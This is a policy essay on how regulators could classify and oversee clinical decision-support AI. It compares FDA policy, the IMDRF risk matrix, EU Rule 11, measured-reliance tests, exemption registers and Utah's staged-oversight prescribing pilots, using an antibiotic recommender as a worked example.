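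An override rate becomes informative when compared with an independent estimate of the software's error rate. Suppose an audit finds errors in 5% of recommendations while staff override 0.1%. Even if every override corrected an error, staff would be catching only 2% of the errors (0.1 divided by 5). A regulator could ask for both numbers and do this calculation without access to the software's code.

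The best way to check whether reviewers catch mistakes is probably to plant some. Airport security services insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An insurer or a hospital could add known wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many reviewers approve, provided that someone intercepts them before they affect a patient. Reviewers who know about the test may become more careful, which would improve the review but make the measurement slightly less accurate.

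Outsiders can check sales material without the company's cooperation. If a vendor promises that one employee can handle 2,000 cases a day, each case gets about 14 seconds of an eight-hour shift. But sales material won't reveal when a buyer misuses an honestly marketed tool, as some of the British employers in the ICO's report did.

### How common it is

Nobody knows how often these practices occur. The cases above came to light through leaked documents, lawsuits, a licensing dispute and researchers who went looking for problems. Cases found this way are more likely to involve large companies and extreme behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Freyer and colleagues found no device approval for any of the 16 health applications they listed, but they describe the list as a selection, and it includes products, such as note-taking tools, that may not need approval.

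Wilson and colleagues propose surveying people who work with such systems about how often they override or follow the AI, and observing them at work. Researchers still had to propose this in 2026, which indicates how little anyone has measured. Companies log much of the relevant information but seldom have a reason to publish it. The lawsuits could bring some of it out for two insurers. Cigna has already given the plaintiffs nearly 2.1 million pages, though the public will see only what reaches the open court record.

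## Classifying by consequence and reliance instead

An advisory label is easy to game because it depends on a claim about how people will use the software. Regulators could instead classify a product by how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone, or by how much its users actually depend on it. They could also keep the label but require developers to record each exemption they claim, or let software act on its own only after a period of human review.

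The antibiotic recommender that FDA has chosen not to regulate, which suggests a single drug, is a good product for comparing these approaches.

### The international risk matrix

The best-known way of combining severity with the software's role comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of national regulators. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts software into four categories, of which IV has the highest impact on patients:

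| What the software's output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

IMDRF calls a condition critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. A serious condition is often curable and progresses at a moderate pace, so the user normally has time to notice a wrong recommendation. Non-serious conditions change slowly and need only minor treatment. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if patients use the software without a specialist's help.

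Software counts as treating or diagnosing if people will use its output for an immediate or near-term action. It counts as driving management if it guides the next test or treatment, such as by predicting disease risk. It counts as merely informing if it offers options or collects information that won't trigger any action soon. In IMDRF's classification, software that reads stroke patients' brain scans falls into category IV, a radiation treatment planner into III, an insulin dose calculator into II and a store of old blood pressure readings into I.

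The matrix would put the chemotherapy software that FDA exempts in category II or higher, because cancer is life-threatening. But IMDRF did not write the matrix as a regulatory classification, and a category imposes no legal duties by itself. IMDRF also says that safety depends on how much users rely on the output and whether they can detect errors, but it leaves both factors out of the categories because a developer's statement of intended use doesn't reveal them. In a follow-up document, IMDRF (2025) gives examples of how to link particular software features to particular risks.

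### Rule 11 in the EU

The EU has a binding rule based on severity. Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation sets the class of software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment:

| Worst effect that such a decision may have | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

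Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. Other medical software is in class I, where the manufacturer largely certifies its own product. An independent organisation called a notified body has to assess software in class IIa or above.

Rule 11 has no exemption for advice that a professional can check. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that software warning prescribers about drug interactions and excessive doses can be a medical device, even though it does not act directly on the patient's body.

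EU guidance translates the international matrix into classes, adding two roles that the rule doesn't mention, driving management and informing it. For a critical condition, software that treats or diagnoses is in class III, software that drives management is in IIb, and software that informs it is in IIa. For a serious condition, software that treats or diagnoses is in IIb and the other two kinds are in IIa. For a non-serious condition, all three are in IIa.

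The main objection to both systems is that they rely on the developer's description of the software's role. The maker of the antibiotic recommender could say that it informs doctors of an option, or that it guides the next treatment. The terms are loose even in IMDRF's own examples. IMDRF puts a risk score for colorectal cancer in high-risk patients in category III because it drives management in a critical condition. It puts a risk score for stroke or heart disease in category II as software that informs, although its definition of "drive" includes predicting risk.

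Under the EU's version, developers gain less by changing "drive" to "inform". The change makes no difference for a serious condition, and for a critical one it lowers the class only from IIb to IIa, which still requires an outside assessment. A regulator could also check the claim later. If doctors usually order the suggested drug within a few minutes, the software is triggering immediate action, regardless of how its instructions describe it.

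### Measured reliance

A reliance test would use evidence of user behavior, such as how long users spend on each recommendation, how often they override it and what share of wrong recommendations they catch. EASA's proposed test for AI tools already depends on whether someone verifies the output. A medical version could go further and set a threshold. For example, a developer might have to show that doctors catch 70% of potentially harmful errors, or else test the software as if nobody checked it.

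A draft law in Utah comes close to this, although it sets no number. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted it on November 24, 2026, for next year's legislative session. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, meaningful review under the draft means that a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

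- reviewing a sample instead of every output
- reviewing an output once the patient already has it
- making sure merely that the software worked or that someone filled in the paperwork
- treating the clinician's silence as approval
- overloading reviewers, or giving them too little time or information to judge each case

Without meaningful review, software that diagnoses, treats or prescribes would count as autonomous and could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. A hospital that allowed doctors ten seconds per recommendation might therefore turn an assistive product into an autonomous one without changing any code. This is uncertain, because the draft also describes assistive software as taking no clinical action without a provider's "affirmative decision", and a hurried click could count as one.

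Reliance is hard to measure before deployment because it depends on the hospital as much as on the software. A developer can run usability tests, but volunteers in a simulation haven't become complacent after months of good advice, and the developer can't know how many patients each doctor will have.

Even after deployment, it takes many cases to measure how often doctors catch wrong recommendations. If 2% of recommendations are wrong and doctors catch half of those, a hospital that audits 1,000 recommendations will find about 20 errors and can estimate the catch rate only to within about 22 percentage points. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 384 errors, which means auditing about 19,000 recommendations. Planting known errors is much quicker, since 100 of them give a margin of about 10 points.

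A regulator could deal with this by assuming full reliance at first and easing the duties once monitoring justifies it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) interprets this as recording outputs, timestamps, overrides and adverse events, among other things. Timestamps give a rough idea of review times, and override rates can be calculated directly from the log. Calculating the catch rate also requires someone to work out which recommendations were wrong.

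Antibiotics make that easier than most treatments do. If the hospital sends a sample to the laboratory, a culture can show within a few days whether the drug works against the patient's bacteria. Suppose cultures show that 150 recommended drugs were unsuitable and doctors had changed 60 of them, a catch rate of 40%. That rate would be unfair to doctors who had no way of knowing the bacteria were resistant. A better measure would count only errors that the patient's record could have revealed, such as a recommendation that ignored an earlier resistant culture.

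Utah's draft applies a similar idea to malpractice. It would presume that a clinician who followed wrong advice met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer. A jury would settle disputes, but the order of events may influence its decision. In a study that Nonalgorithmic cites, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand.

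The main drawback of a reliance test is that it requires continuous monitoring of staff, who may resent it or start overriding good advice to look independent. Developers would also be answerable for hospitals' staffing decisions. Utah's draft gives hospitals duties of their own, including keeping a written record of who may act on each AI tool's output and when a clinician must review it. Hospitals may soon find it harder to get information about the software. From December 28, a federal rule will no longer require certified health record systems to disclose how predictive tools were built and how well they perform.

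### Exemptions on the record

A less burdensome reform would keep the exemption but require developers to claim it publicly. Under Article 6(4) of the EU's AI Act, a provider that considers an Annex III system exempt from the high-risk rules must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration duty in November 2025, but legislators kept it in the 2026 amendments.

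As first adopted, the Act required each entry to state the system's intended purpose, the exemption condition the provider relies on and a short summary of its reasons. Most entries would be public, so anyone could compare a vendor's claim that its hiring tool performs a "narrow procedural task" with the vendor's advertisements. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

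This would solve part of the problem that researchers had with New York City's hiring law, where they could not tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. A missing entry could still mean that a vendor had broken the rule or that its product was never on the Annex III list. A register also would not show how customers use the product. But writing an entry would take little effort, since a provider should have worked out its reasons anyway.

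The antibiotic recommender couldn't use this exemption, which applies only to AI systems that are high-risk because they are on the Annex III list. According to the European Commission, a system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs third-party assessment. Medical software that uses AI and is in class IIa or above generally falls into this second group. The 2026 amendments let the Commission, not the provider, limit some of the AI Act's requirements for products if sector rules give equivalent protection.

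The US has no such register for exempt clinical software. If it did, the maker of the antibiotic recommender would have to state publicly why only one drug was clinically appropriate, and infectious disease specialists could dispute that explanation.

### Staged oversight in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

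Here human review is temporary and serves partly to collect evidence, whereas under an advisory label, review is assumed to continue indefinitely and collects none. Nolla also remains legally responsible. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months from the launch, bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for harm from the AI's outputs and from suggesting in its advertising that the state endorses the company.

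A few hundred patients are too few to rule out rare serious errors, though. If the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the upper limit on the true rate, at 95% confidence, is still about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it is about 0.6%. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious error, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none in the first 500. That much evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause lasting harm, but it would be far too little for an antibiotic that has to work the first time.

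Automation bias could also make the first stage's results look better than they are, unless physicians choose a treatment for some patients before they see the AI's choice.

An older Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, covers renewals of 192 drugs for conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived its own requirements for the programme and that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

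Doctronic gives the state a comparison of the AI's output and the supervising clinician's decision for each case, graded by the risk to the patient. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state said that no reported incident posed more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The case-by-case comparisons are useful, but they can't reveal cases where the clinician and the AI made the same mistake.

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board wanted the pilot suspended and argued that a renewal requires clinical reassessment. The worry is reasonable because a patient whose kidney function has worsened since the last blood test can look like a routine renewal to both the AI and the person checking its work.

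Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that the pilot continued, but a practitioner was still authorising every request in November. Staged oversight can therefore take much longer than its design suggests, and it also needs a standard for moving to the next stage. Tanner quotes Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm and answering, "We don't know".

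Utah's draft law treats these pilots consistently. It would not count checking the software's output afterwards, or checking only a sample of it, as meaningful review. Nolla's software would therefore be classed as autonomous in the later stages of its pilot, and could operate only under an agreement like the one it already has.

### One antibiotic recommender under each test

The results depend on where doctors use the recommender. In the table below, a clinic doctor has ten minutes to treat a bladder infection, while a hospital doctor has one minute to choose a drug for a patient with suspected sepsis.

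| Test | Bladder infection, ten minutes | Suspected sepsis, one minute |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's 2026 policy | Not enforced if only one drug is clinically appropriate | Device under FDA oversight, because the decision is urgent |
| International matrix | Category I or II, depending on the stated role | Category III, arguably IV |
| EU Rule 11, with the EU guidance | Class IIa | Class IIb, or III if one reads the rule literally |
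| Measured reliance | Lighter duties if doctors prove to catch most errors | Full testing, since doctors can check very little |
| AI Act exemption | Not available | Not available |
| Staged oversight | Possible, with cultures to confirm the choices | Unsafe beyond the first stage |

The tests give largely the same result for sepsis and differ most over the bladder infection. FDA would take no action on the product, while EU law would require a notified body to assess it before sale. Several antibiotics usually suit a bladder infection, so a program that names only one might fall outside FDA's enforcement policy, while one that lists three could be fully exempt. This difference is odd, because the list would probably do little to help a doctor notice that the software had ignored an allergy.

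Only the reliance test could change the order of the two columns. If a specialist pharmacist reviews every antibiotic on the ward within the hour, the hospital may correct many wrong choices before they do much harm, while the clinic doctor may accept every suggestion despite having ten minutes. Severity would still justify more caution with sepsis, so a regulator would do better to combine severity with measured reliance than to use reliance alone.

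### The cost of wider regulation

Stricter classification would also affect software that is unlikely to hurt anyone. The FDA exempts a program that suggests which type of over-the-counter allergy medicine would suit a patient and lists the available products. The international matrix would put it in category I, but in the EU it would probably be in class IIa because it informs a treatment decision. Class IIa requires certification by a notified body, which can take more than a year. Under the EU's previous device law, most stand-alone software was in class I, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Rule 11 so that more software could be in the lower classes.

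Delay would do the most harm in places such as a rural clinic that has no infection specialist and might prescribe better with an imperfect recommender than with none. Supporters of Utah's pilots make a similar case about patients who struggle to see a clinician to renew a prescription.

Fixed costs also favour large companies. If certification cost €300,000, a vendor with 300 hospital customers would spend €1,000 per hospital, and one with ten customers would spend €30,000. Khan and Saeed describe another disadvantage for small developers. A company that builds a medical product on someone else's general-purpose model takes on the full duties of a high-risk provider, but may have no contractual way to get the documentation it needs from the model's developer. A large company that trains its own models doesn't have this problem.

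In the US, state laws add to the burden. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to figures Tanner cites. A large vendor can pay lawyers to follow them all.

A reliance test could favour large companies even more than certification does. The supplier of a hospital's electronic records already holds the timestamps and overrides, so a small developer might have to buy its evidence from a competitor. A small hospital would also need years to record enough errors to calculate a useful catch rate.

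These are good reasons to keep the heaviest duties for software that could cause serious harm. They are weak objections to a register, which costs a small developer little more than a large one. Regulators could also pay for shared sets of test cases with known answers, so that each company doesn't have to assemble its own. They would have to keep some cases secret so that developers couldn't tune their software to pass.
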